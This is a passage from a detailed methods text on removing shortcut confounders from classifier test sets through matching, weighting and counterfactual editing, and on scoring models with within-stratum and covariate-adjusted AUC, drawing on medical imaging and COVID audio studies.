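Finding more pairs doesn't guarantee better balance. In the age example, optimal matching keeps all four people, so age separates positives from negatives as well as it did before matching. The positive is older in three of the four possible comparisons, which is an AUC of 0.75. The 10-year caliper was too wide for such a small group, and no pairing algorithm can correct that.

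If negatives are plentiful, researchers sometimes match each positive with two negatives. When Ngo and colleagues tried this with calipers of five, 24 cases got two controls and 12 got only one. In a test set, this mixture would break the condition that the share of positives is the same at every value of the confounder, because the share would be a third in some groups and half in others. If young positives got two negatives more often than old ones, youth would predict a negative label. Counting each negative as half a case when two are matched to the same positive solves the problem.

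### Distances over mixed variables

To match on several variables by distance, the tester has to combine differences in years, kilograms and categories into one number. Gower's distance does this by putting each difference on a scale from 0 to 1 and taking the average. For cases i and j and K variables,

d(i, j) = [d₁(i, j) + d₂(i, j) + … + d_K(i, j)] / K.

For a numerical variable, each term is the absolute difference between the two cases' values, divided by the variable's range in the data. For a categorical variable, the term is 0 if the two cases agree and 1 if they don't.

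In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used this distance on a test set of 5,970 hip X-rays, 207 of which showed a fracture. They calculated the distance between every fracture case and every control, then repeatedly picked the closest unused control for each case. They built one set matched on age and sex, another on all patient variables, and a third on both patient variables and hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order.

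Giving all variables equal weight can produce odd pairs. Suppose the variables are age, sex, scanner and recent fall, and ages range from 20 to 100. An 80-year-old woman with a fracture has two possible partners, each differing from her on only one variable. One is a woman of 60, at a distance of (20/80)/4, or about 0.06. The other is a woman of 80 whose X-ray came from a different scanner, at a distance of 1/4, or 0.25. The procedure therefore selects the woman who is 20 years younger. If this seems wrong, the tester can give age more weight in the average or set a separate caliper for it. Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fractures in every matched set, so even a case with no close counterpart received a partner.

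Errors and gaps in the data also affect the distance. One mistyped body mass index (BMI) of 600 would stretch the range and make real differences in BMI look tiny. Badgeley and colleagues removed BMI values above 60 before matching. They treated missing values in categorical variables as a separate category, predicted missing BMI values from the other variables, and filled gaps in other numerical variables with the median.

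When all the variables are numerical, the Mahalanobis distance is a common alternative. It measures differences relative to each variable's spread and adjusts for correlations, so that differences in height and weight, for example, do not count as entirely separate.

### Propensity scores

When there are many confounders, few cases match closely on all of them. Propensity score matching replaces the confounders with a single number. In a treatment study, the propensity score is the probability that a patient receives the treatment, given the patient's characteristics. In a test set, it is the probability that a case is positive given its confounders, e(Z) = P(Y=1 | Z). The tester fits a model, usually logistic regression, to predict the label from the confounders and converts each predicted probability e into log-odds, log(e/(1 − e)). The tester then pairs each positive with the nearest negative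 on this scale within a caliper. *Propensity score interval matching* reports two usual recommendations for the caliper, 0.25 and 0.2 standard deviations of the score.

Among cases with the same propensity score, the confounders provide no further information about the label. Pairing cases by score therefore balances all the confounders on average, even if the two cases in a pair are quite different. In the UK data, infected people were younger and had more symptoms, so a young person without a cough could have the same score as an older person with one.

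Matching on propensity scores only works if the model that produces them is right. A logistic regression that treats gender and symptoms separately would miss gender differences that cancel out across symptom groups, and matching on its predictions would leave those differences in the test set. Ngo and colleagues rejected propensity scores because they wanted matched cases to agree exactly on four variables, which the method cannot guarantee.

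King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, object to propensity score matching more generally. In a completely randomised experiment, treatment is assigned by chance alone, so the treated and untreated groups can happen to differ in age. In a fully blocked experiment, researchers group similar people before randomising within each group, which prevents such differences on the variables used for grouping. Other matching methods can approximate the blocked experiment, but propensity score matching can only approximate the completely randomised one. Once it has done so, narrowing the caliper further deletes cases more or less at random, and smaller random groups are less alike. The gap in mean age between two random groups of 1,000 people is typically about 0.04 standard deviations, and between two groups of 100 it is about 0.14. King and Nielsen call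 it a paradox that stricter matching makes the balance worse. They add that imbalance lets researchers choose among statistical models that give different answers, and so bias the conclusion.

Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that the remaining differences between partners are random and cancel out over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measure of imbalance counts a difference in either direction as positive, so differences that cancel out still add to it. The measure rises mainly because the sample is shrinking. Wan sees no reason to keep narrowing the caliper after the groups are balanced, and attributes the bias that King and Nielsen demonstrated to picking the largest of many estimates, not to the matching. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) questions the proposed alternatives. The propensity score is the coarsest score that still balances the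 confounders, so matching on anything finer, including the original variables, would worsen the problems of using each control only once.

Part of this dispute doesn't apply to test sets, because nobody has to choose a statistical model for a treatment effect afterwards. Random differences favour neither class on average, as Wan rightly says, but a test set is a single sample, and a confounder that happens to predict the label in that sample can change a classifier's score. Exact matching prevents this, whereas propensity score matching prevents it only on average. The distinction hardly matters with thousands of pairs, but with 100, chance differences can easily move the AUC of a classifier that uses only age by 0.04 in either direction. A sensible compromise is to match exactly on the strongest confounders and use the propensity score for the rest. *Evaluating Propensity Score Methods in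 a Quasi-Experimental Study* took this approach, matching exactly on race, which had remained unbalanced after ordinary propensity score matching.

### Balance without pairs

A tester can also balance a set without forming any pairs. Chyzhyk and colleagues do this by deleting cases, in a procedure they call confound-isolating cross-validation. It minimises the mutual information between label and confounder, which is the average over all cases of log r, where

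r = p(y, z) / [p(y) · p(z)].

The ratio r compares how common a combination of label y and confounder value z is with how common it would be if the two were independent. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with all the cases and estimate r for each.
2. Discard four cases at random, with probabilities proportional to r, so that over-represented combinations lose the most.
3. Estimate r again for the remaining cases, and repeat until a fifth of the data is left. This fifth is the test set, and the discarded cases form the training set.
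4. Repeat the whole process with different random numbers to obtain several test sets.

In the UK data, with symptoms as the confounder, r would start at 1.95 for infected people with symptoms and at 0.07 for infected people without them. An infected person with symptoms would therefore be about 29 times as likely to go in the first round.

The main advantage is that the method also works when the quantity to predict is continuous and there are no positives and negatives to pair. Chyzhyk and colleagues used it to test whether brain scans of 608 people predict fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) independently of age. The correlation between intelligence and age was −0.67 at the start, −0.17 when half the people remained, and close to zero in the final test set.

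If the label and the confounder are too closely related, however, the procedure has few cases to choose from and produces nearly the same test set every time, so averaging over several test sets adds no information. Chyzhyk and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many cases two test sets have in common. Two random fifths of the data would share about 20% of their cases, and the test sets in this study shared between 27% and 36%. As with the UK split, the cases excluded from the test set go into the training set, so confounding there is stronger than in the original data.

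Weighting keeps every case but counts some more than others. Inverse-probability weighting gives each case a weight of 1/P(Y=y | Z=z), where P(Y=y | Z=z) is the fraction of cases in its stratum that have the same label. In the UK data, 70% of people with symptoms and 2.4% of people without them were infected, so an infected person has a weight of 1.4 with symptoms and 42 without. After weighting, infected and uninfected people have the same total weight in each stratum.

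The large weights make the result imprecise. The 446 infected people without symptoms are 3% of all infected people but carry just over half of their total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted cases that would estimate an average with the same precision. Overlap weights avoid the problem by giving each positive the share of negatives in its stratum as its weight, and each negative the share of positives. No weight can then exceed 1. For the UK data and symptoms as the only confounder, the methods compare as follows:

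| | Effective positives | Effective negatives | Share with symptoms in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 5,994 | 5,994 | 93% |
| Inverse-probability weights | 1,690 | 17,230 | 49% |
| Overlap weights | 11,590 | 6,840 | 90% |

Overlap weights make better use of the data in this case than matching, which discards 7,205 infected people for lack of partners. Inverse-probability weights are better if the tester wants people without symptoms to count in proportion to their number in the study. Maruo and colleagues compared matching with three weighting schemes in simulated treatment studies. Overlap weights gave the most precise results of the three schemes, and adding 10% more data usually changed weighted estimates less than matched ones, except when samples were small.

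With many confounders, weights have to come from an estimated propensity score, so they depend on the model used to estimate it, as propensity score matching does. King and Nielsen's objection to matching on the score does not apply to weighting. No choice of weights can help if a stratum contains only one class, because it has no cases of the other class to weight.

Editing can fill such gaps by creating the missing cases. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) add pacemakers to chest X-rays or remove them with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They add noise to an X-ray, then remove the noise while a pacemaker classifier steers the result towards an image with or without a pacemaker. An automatically generated mask restricts the changes to a small region. They start from a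 test set in which all combinations of diagnosis and pacemaker status are equally common, produce a second version with the pacemaker status of every image reversed, and measure how much a diagnostic classifier's predictions change.

Text is easier to edit. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a language model to change only the parts of a text that express the shortcut. When a classifier has to infer a person's occupation from a biography, for example, those parts are the names and pronouns that indicate gender. Matton and colleagues use the edited texts to correct a classifier's predictions, but the same edits could produce a balanced test set. If the set includes a male and a female version of every biography, gender is independent of occupation, and the tester doesn't have to drop any biographies.

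Editing existing cases removes the need to find suitable ones, but it requires assumptions about the editor. Matton and colleagues assume that the editor changes the shortcut completely, leaves everything relevant to the label unchanged, and produces texts like those in the training data. They note that one change may need only a small substitution while another leads to longer or less fluent text. In a test set, these differences could become a new confounder. If a tester edits only negatives, because only negatives are missing from some stratum, a classifier could identify them by the signs of editing. Editing both classes in both directions is safer. Some confounders are also hard to separate from the target. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, as Sharma points out, so an edit that makes a retina look older might also make it look more diseased.

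### Checks on the finished set

The usual check compares the average of each confounder in the two classes. The standardised mean difference divides the gap between the averages by the typical spread within a class:

d = (mean of positives − mean of negatives) / √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2],

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the two classes. Wan gives the common rule of thumb that d should be between −0.1 and 0.1. If the variable follows a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, a difference of 0.1 means that the variable alone has an AUC of 0.53.

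In the delirium study, matching reduced the standardised difference in cognitive performance from −0.75 to −0.22 but did not eliminate it, even though no patient differed from their partner by more than five points. A classifier that detected only cognitive performance would have an AUC of about 0.56 on this set. Chance alone could produce a difference of −0.22 among 39 pairs, but it has the same direction as before matching, which suggests that some of it is left over from the original imbalance.

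Badgeley and colleagues instead tested whether each variable still had a statistically significant association with fracture, and found fewer such associations as they matched on more variables. A drop in significant associations is weaker evidence of balance when the matched set is much smaller than the original, because a small set can fail to show a real association. The standardised difference does not have this problem, but it only compares averages. If half the positives are aged 30, half are 80, and the negatives are all 55, the average ages are equal, yet a classifier could separate the classes perfectly by checking whether a person is 55.

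A confounder-only baseline can detect shortcuts that remain after matching. The tester trains a classifier on the confounders alone and scores it on the finished set. Pigoli and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the questionnaire and other participant data. Its AUC was 0.95 on a random split and 0.59 on the matched set, so matching had removed most, but not all, of the shortcut signal. The rest probably came from age differences within the ten-year bands and from unmatched variables, such as fever or loss of taste. An AUC of 0.59 is therefore a better reference point than 0.5 for a classifier's score on the matched set.

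A baseline trained on the original data, like this one, measures how well the shortcuts available in training still work on the matched set. Training a new baseline on part of the matched set and scoring it on the rest can also reveal associations that matching introduced. If it were scored on the same cases it was trained on, its AUC would usually exceed 0.5 by chance, especially in a small set. Even when a baseline is scored on separate cases, its AUC varies by chance. On 79 pairs of eyes matched for age, Sharma's baseline, which used age and sex, had an AUC of 0.44. This is not a sign of a problem, because with so few pairs, chance typically moves the AUC of an uninformative score by about 0.05.

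The choice of partners can also change the result. *Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates* matched the same simulated sample of 500 people 1,000 times in different random orders and estimated a treatment's effect each time. In one matched set, the treatment appeared to cut the odds of the outcome by almost half, and in another it appeared to multiply them by ten. Half of the odds ratios lay between 1.11 and 1.67, but a researcher who tried enough random orders could have reported very different results. Maruo and colleagues recommend matching from the lowest propensity score to the highest, or taking the median estimate over many random orders.

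Evaluators can match a test set repeatedly with different pairings, score the classifier on each version, and report the median and range. Sharma used 20 random pairings to measure how much performance disease classifiers lost when age and sex information was removed from their inputs, and found small but consistent losses in two settings where a single pairing had shown no significant loss. Because the pairings reuse many of the same patients, their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on which patients were paired, but not that it would hold for other patients.

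All these decisions should be final before anyone scores a model. King and Nielsen report that specialists in matching uniformly advise against looking at outcomes while matching, because people tend to favour the results they hope for even when they try not to. In a classifier test, those outcomes are the classifier's scores. A developer who sees them first could widen the caliper, drop a variable or change the random order until the AUC looks good, and a critic could do the same until it looks bad. The tester should write down the variables, calipers, matching order and random seeds in advance, and base any adjustments on the balance checks, which do not involve the classifier. The split between training and test data must also keep all images of one patient on the same side, as Badgeley and colleagues did, so that a classifier cannot score by recognising patients from its training data.

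## How to score a model on a matched set

The within-stratum AUC scores a classifier on a matched set by comparing positives only with negatives that have the same confounder values. This avoids a problem with the ordinary, pooled AUC, which compares every positive with every negative. The pooled AUC can be too low for a classifier that combines the confounder with real signal, as it was for the audio classifier with the symptom bonus.

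### Why pooling lowers the AUC after matching

Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives from two strata, hospitals A and B. At hospital A, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for negatives and 1 for positives. At hospital B, both means are 2 higher, perhaps because the scanner there produces brighter images. The AUC within each hospital is 0.76. Hospital B treats sicker patients, so 80% of the positives come from it but only 20% of the negatives.

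*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives a formula that splits an overall AUC into comparisons within groups and between groups, each weighted by how common it is. For the two hospitals, it gives the following:

| Positive from | Negative from | Chance that the positive scores higher | Share of comparisons before matching | Share after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.76 | 16% | 25% |
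| B | B | 0.76 | 16% | 25% |
| B | A | 0.98 | 64% | 25% |
| A | B | 0.24 | 4% | 25% |
| Pooled AUC | | | 0.88 | 0.69 |

One-to-one matching keeps 200 pairs at each hospital, and the pooled AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.69. Only 0.12 of that drop comes from removing the shortcut, because the classifier separates patients of the same hospital with an AUC of 0.76. The other 0.07 comes from pooling the hospitals. The chance that a positive scores higher than a negative is 0.76 within a hospital. It rises to 0.98 when the positive is from B and the negative from A, and it can't go above 1. It falls much further, to 0.24, when the positive is from A and the negative from B. After matching, these two cross-hospital comparisons are equally common, and their average is only 0.61.

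Janes and Pepe describe the general problem in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (2006). If a covariate (their word for a variable such as hospital or age) shifts the scores of positives and negatives equally and is independent of the label, pooling makes the classifier look worse than it is in any stratum. For example, radiologists have long known that pooling the ratings of several readers lowers the measured accuracy, because the readers use the rating scale differently. Matching creates the same situation by making the covariate independent of the label. Janes and Pepe therefore say that the analysis must adjust for the covariate even when the cases are matched on it.

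Without matching, pooling the cases can overstate or understate a classifier's performance. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) gives examples of both. In its examples of overstatement, the error arises because high values of the covariate are associated with the disease. Pooling makes no difference if the covariate doesn't affect the scores of negatives.

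The loss can be much larger than 0.07. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks every positive above every negative in its own group, but also ranks all of one group above all of the next. Half of each group is positive, so the set is balanced. With K groups of equal size, a fraction 1/K of the comparisons between a positive and a negative are within a group, and the score ranks all of these correctly. It ranks half of the rest correctly. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.5 + 1/(2K), which is 0.75 for two groups and 0.55 for ten. A tester who saw only the 0.55 would probably discard a classifier that makes no ranking errors within any group.

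### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive answer changes. The area under the curve is the AUC. Each point on the ordinary curve uses one threshold for everybody. In the hospital example, a threshold of 1.5 flags 7% of the negatives at A and 69% of those at B. These average to a false positive rate of 38% on the matched set, and the sensitivity at that threshold is 62%.

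Janes and Pepe's covariate-adjusted ROC curve uses a separate threshold for each covariate value, chosen so that the false positive rate is the same everywhere. With S as the score, Y as the label and Z as the covariate,

AROC(t) = P(S > c_Z(t) | Y = 1),

where c_Z(t) is the score that a share t of the negatives with covariate value Z exceed. Holding the false positive rate at 38% in both hospitals takes a threshold of about 0.31 at A and 2.31 at B, and the sensitivity is then 76% instead of 62%. The area under this curve is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative with the same covariate value, here 0.76.

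Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, estimate the curve by comparing each positive with similar negatives:

1. For each positive, find the negatives with the same covariate value.
2. Calculate the share of those negatives that score lower, counting ties as half. This is the positive's percentile. If 15 of 20 negatives score lower, it is 0.75.
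3. Average the percentiles over all positives to get the area. For the curve itself, the sensitivity at a false positive rate of t is the share of positives whose percentile is at least 1 − t.

If each positive has only one partner and no two cases share exact values, every percentile is 0, 0.5 or 1. The area is then the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher, counting ties as half. This is the easiest figure to calculate on caliper-matched pairs, but each positive's percentile is crude.

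A regression can use the data more fully. The tester fits a line to the negatives' scores, S = β₀ + β₁Z + error, and uses it to estimate each positive's percentile among negatives with the same value of Z. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the percentile is Φ((S − β₀ − β₁Z)/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a percentile. Janes and colleagues also describe a version that estimates the distribution of errors from the data. Both versions assume the line is roughly right, so if a scanner affected only the oldest patients' scores, for example, the regression would need an extra term.

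Fan, Pepe and Seymour (2013) described a simpler method for matched data in *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the score, the matching variables and the product of the score with each matching variable, then draw an ordinary ROC curve for the regression's predictions. This works because the matching variables don't predict the label by themselves in matched data, so they can only help by putting the scores on a common scale. In simulations with 50 positives and 50 negatives, the average estimate of the area under the curve was within 0.005 of the true value. With 20 of each, it was up to 0.009 too high, probably because the regression is fitted to the same cases it is scored on.

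Janes and Pepe applied their method to PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Their data came from 429 men who developed the cancer within 12 years of giving blood and 1,287 who did not, with each case matched to three controls within a year of his age. Older men have higher PSA levels, so a pooled curve would be too high in an unmatched sample, because it would include the effect of age, and too low in the matched one. On the adjusted curve, the test would have identified 18% of the future patients with a false positive rate of 2.5% at every age, and 27% with a rate of 5%.

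The adjusted curve doesn't change if the tester selects negatives by covariate value, and it doesn't require a matched set. In the hospital example, the tester could compare each of the 1,000 positives with all the negatives from the same hospital and get the same 0.76 without discarding anyone. If the data are already labelled and the strata are large, this is the better way to estimate the within-stratum AUC. Matching is more useful when each new control costs money. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that matching is often the most efficient way to choose controls by covariate, provided the analysis adjusts for the matching variables.

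### Choosing between the pooled and the within-stratum AUC

The within-stratum AUC measures how well the classifier separates cases that are alike on the confounder, but not whether one threshold would work across all strata. A hospital group that used the same threshold at A and B would get the 69% false positive rate at B, and could not have predicted it from an AUC of 0.76. Movahhedrad and colleagues make a similar distinction. An average of within-group AUCs is suitable if the scores only rank cases inside each group, and a pooled AUC is suitable if one ranking has to cover all groups. Even then, the pooled AUC of a matched set describes a population in which the confounder is unrelated to the label, and few classifiers will be used on such a population.

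Reporting both the pooled AUC and the within-stratum AUC takes little extra work. If the within-stratum AUC of a matched set is clearly higher than the pooled AUC, the classifier's scores vary with the confounder. Further testing is needed to tell whether this is a shortcut or a harmless difference in scale.

Computing AUC on a mixture of groups instead of within each group can reverse a comparison between two methods. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to four sets of questions, using 35 methods for estimating how likely each answer was to be wrong. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUC on all four question sets but the lower AUC on some mixture of them. When the researchers rescaled each method's scores so that their ranks were distributed alike in every question set, all 66 reversals disappeared. However,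 this rescaling also removes any real difference in risk between the question sets.

Pooling can also hide the absence of a signal. Researchers had reported that probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, can predict from the first few tokens of the model's reasoning whether its final answer will be right. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed one such probe, which had a pooled AUC of 0.849 after four tokens but an AUC of 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Its pooled score apparently reflected the difficulty of the problems rather than the quality of the attempts. A measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached an AUC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. If a test has only one attempt per problem, the within-problem AUC cannot be calculated because every comparison is between different problems.

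A probe trained to rank attempts across problems may not have learned what separates attempts at the same problem, so Bulut also trained a probe to separate those. The average signal was small, and most of it came from three problems that the model rarely failed.

An average over strata also needs weights. Janes and Pepe's area weights each stratum by its number of positives. Adding up all within-stratum comparisons gives large strata even more weight, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of pairs. A simple average weights all strata equally. In the UK data matched on symptoms, people with symptoms get 93% of the weight under the first scheme, 99% under the second and 50% under the third. If a classifier had an AUC of 0.60 among people with symptoms and 0.80 among the rest, these schemes would give 0.61, 0.60 and 0.70. When strata differ this much, reporting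 each one separately is better.

For decisions about patients, Janes and colleagues prefer sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate to any area under the ROC curve. Doctors never have to say which of two people is ill, and most of the area comes from false positive rates that no screening programme would accept.

### Metrics that depend on the share of positives

One-to-one matching makes half of the test set positive, whatever the share was before. Some metrics change for this reason alone. The most important is precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive:

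precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)],

where π is the share of positives, which was 3.5% in the hip-fracture X-rays of Badgeley and colleagues. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would have a precision of 22% on these images. On a one-to-one matched set, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 89%. A report that quoted only precision would make the classifier look four times as good on the test that was meant to be harder.

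The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, has the same defect. For random guessing, this area equals the share of positives, so matching would raise it from about 0.035 to 0.5. F1, which depends partly on precision, would rise from 0.35 to 0.84. The accuracy of labelling every X-ray as unbroken would fall from 96.5% to 50%. Predicted probabilities that were correct on the original set will look too low on the matched set, because fractures are far more common there.

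Sensitivity uses only the positives and specificity uses only the negatives, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. The AUC doesn't either, because it uses pairs of one positive and one negative. Matching can still change all three by changing which positives and negatives are in the set.

To estimate the precision a user would see, the tester can put the user's share of positives into the formula, but the sensitivity and specificity still come from the matched cases. The tester can also undo the selection with inverse-probability weights, which weight each case by the inverse of its chance of having been selected. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, examines this weighting for the AUC in studies that match controls to cases. The weighted result estimates performance in the original population, including any gain from shortcuts, so it measures something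 different from the matched AUC.

### Resampling by pair

Most testers estimate the uncertainty of an AUC by bootstrapping. They sample with replacement from the test set to make a new one of the same size, then recalculate the AUC. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results indicates how much the AUC might differ in another sample.

When resampling a matched set, the tester should draw whole pairs. If the tester draws cases one at a time, some of the new sets will by chance have more positives than negatives from hospital B, and others fewer. The hospital would then predict the label in those sets, which the matching had prevented. If the pairs were formed at random within large strata, the two cases in a pair have no special connection, so the tester can instead draw positives and negatives separately within each stratum.

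Cases can also be related because they come from the same person. Janes and colleagues compared two hearing tests for newborns on 5,056 ears, adjusting for age and sex. Because two ears of one baby are not independent, they resampled babies rather than ears. They compared both tests on each new sample and recorded the difference in area under the ROC curve, which accounts for both tests being used on the same ears. The areas were 0.63 and 0.60, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.01, so the data could not show which test was better.

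A permutation test shows whether an AUC could have arisen without any signal. The tester shuffles the labels many times and checks how often the shuffled AUC is as high as the real one. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) points out that, after matching, the labels must be shuffled only within the matched strata. Its example is a classifier that recognises depression from movement-sensor data. The classifier's AUC was 0.928, but patients had worn the sensors for 17.1 days on average and controls for 22.7. On data matched for recording length, the AUC was 0.890.

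Shuffling labels within strata gives an average AUC of 0.5 only if the strata are balanced. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of classifiers that use eye movements, included a task of predicting correctness across several programs. Shuffling the labels within each program left the differences between programs intact, and a classifier that could recognise the program still had an average AUC of 0.71. In the hospital example, the average would be 0.77 before matching and 0.50 after it. The correct baseline for the 0.88 on the original data is therefore 0.77, not 0.5.

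### A random set of the same size

A matched set differs from the original test set in its size, its share of positives and the link between confounder and label. In a fair comparison, only that link should differ, so the tester can compare the matched set with a random subset of the original data that has as many positives and as many negatives, as the hip-fracture study did.

A small test set does not bias the AUC, but it makes the estimate less precise. A classifier's result could therefore lose statistical significance on the matched set just because the set is small. If the result stays significant on random sets of the same size, set size alone does not explain the loss. Drawing many random sets is better than drawing one because it shows how much the AUC varies by chance. With 400 positives and 400 negatives, the standard error would be about 0.012 for the pooled AUC of 0.88 and 0.019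 for the AUC of 0.69.

The test for the difference depends on whether the two sets share cases. If they don't, the squared standard errors add, so the difference here has a standard error of √(0.012² + 0.019²), or about 0.022, and a fall of 0.19 is far larger than chance would explain. The usual tests for comparing two AUCs would be wrong here because they assume two classifiers have scored the same cases. If the sets share cases, as they will when both come from one collection, their AUCs tend to rise and fall together. With exact strata, the tester can bootstrap the whole procedure: resample the original collection, build both sets from each new sample and record the difference.

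Even this comparison does not isolate the shortcut perfectly, because pooling lowers the matched AUC as described above. The within-stratum AUC should therefore be reported alongside it. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) offers a useful check that splits a change in AUC into the part due to a different mix of comparisons and the part due to a different ordering of scores within each kind of comparison. In the hospital example, only the mix changed. If the within-stratum AUC changes after matching by more than chance allows, the matching has selected cases that are easier or harder to classify.

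### Test sets with the association reversed

A tester can go beyond removing the association between confounder and label by reversing it. In a reversed version of the hospital example, 20% of the positives and 80% of the negatives come from hospital B. The table below gives the pooled AUC of three classifiers on each version. The third classifier does not use the hospital but detects a weaker sign of the disease.

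| Classifier | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the hospital | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Combines a real sign with the hospital | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Uses only a weaker real sign | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On the balanced set, the last two classifiers look the same. On the reversed set, one falls below chance and the other is unaffected. A balanced set shows how well a classifier does when the shortcut is useless, and a reversed set also shows how much the shortcut hurts when it predicts the wrong label. This matters if the classifier will be used where the associations differ from those in the data set.

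A classifier with an AUC below 0.5 on a reversed set can still have learned something besides the shortcut. The classifier that scores 0.44 separates patients of the same hospital with an AUC of 0.76. The AUC on a reversed set also depends on how strongly the tester reversed the association, so it doesn't estimate performance in any particular setting.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used all three kinds of test set to compare ways of preventing shortcuts. They had three tasks, each with one confounder:

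- detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder;
- telling handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9, with line thickness as the confounder;
- detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, on eye scans, where an artificial image filter was the confounder.

They selected the training data so that 95% of the images followed the shortcut, for example thin lines for low digits and thick lines for high ones. The original test set was the one supplied with each collection. The balanced set had no association between the shortcut feature and the label, and in the reversed set 95% of the images had combinations that were rare in training.

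Standard training is the baseline. Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations during training until they are as common as the others. Feature disentanglement divides the network's representation of an image into one part for the diagnosis and another for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. The version in the table measures this dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. The figures are average AUCs over five training runs.

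| Task | Training method | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Standard | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| | Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| | Rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Digits | Standard | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| | Rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | Rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Eye scans | Standard | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
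| | Rebalancing | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| | Rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Comparing original and balanced scores can only expose a shortcut that works on the original test set. The chest X-rays show this most clearly. The standard network had the same AUC on the original and balanced sets, but its AUC fell to 0.46 on the reversed set, which indicates that it was using the patient's sex. Balancing the original test set changed little because that set, unlike the training data, had not been selected to follow the shortcut.

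Rebalancing raised the AUC on the balanced set from 0.79 to 0.88, so results on that set did partly reflect the problem. The standard network evidently recognised the fluid less well because it relied on sex. But nobody could have known this without a better network to compare with the 0.79.

Reversed scores can be noisy. On the eye scans, the standard network's reversed score of 0.74 had a standard deviation of 0.15 between training runs, against 0.05 on the balanced set. Runs that score similarly on balanced data can evidently differ a lot in how much they rely on the shortcut, so a single run is weak evidence.

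On the X-rays, adding disentanglement to rebalancing barely improved the AUC. Müller and Berens also tested whether a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for the diagnosis. Its accuracy was 85% after standard training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with disentanglement, compared with 50% for guessing. So the rebalanced network still carried information about sex, though its scores on the reversed set suggest that its diagnoses depended little on it.

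How much better a method does than standard training on a reversed set also depends on how many of the training images follow the shortcut. On the reversed digit set, no method did much better than standard training until more than 85% of the training images followed the shortcut. At 98%, the best methods were ahead by 0.25 to 0.30. For the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70 to 85%.

The main practical obstacle is that a reversed set consists almost entirely of the rarest cases. In the UK audio data, a set where 95% of positives have no symptoms can contain only about 470 positives, compared with 5,994 in the set matched on symptoms.

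## What matching costs: fewer cases and a different population

Matching nearly always shrinks the data. In the UK audio study, matching on recruitment route alone reduced 37,018 submissions to 1,126 pairs. A smaller test set gives a less precise estimate of AUC. The remaining cases also differ from those the classifier will be used on, which can happen even when the matched set is very large.

### Every extra variable splits the strata

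With exact one-to-one matching, the number of pairs is

pairs = Σ min(Pₛ, Nₛ),

where Pₛ and Nₛ are the numbers of positives and negatives in stratum s. A stratum with 90 positives and 10 negatives gives 10 pairs, and collecting more positives for it would not give an eleventh.

Matching on more variables leaves fewer pairs, even if none of the variables is related to the label. Suppose a tester has 200 positives and 200 negatives, spread at random across two sexes, six age bands, four scanners and five hospitals, all equally common.

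| Matched on | Strata | Expected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 192 |
| Sex and age band | 12 | 174 |
| Sex, age band and scanner | 48 | 146 |
| Sex, age band, scanner and hospital | 240 | 88 |

With 240 strata, most positives have no unpaired negative left in their own stratum. If the matching variables predict the label, even more positives go unmatched.

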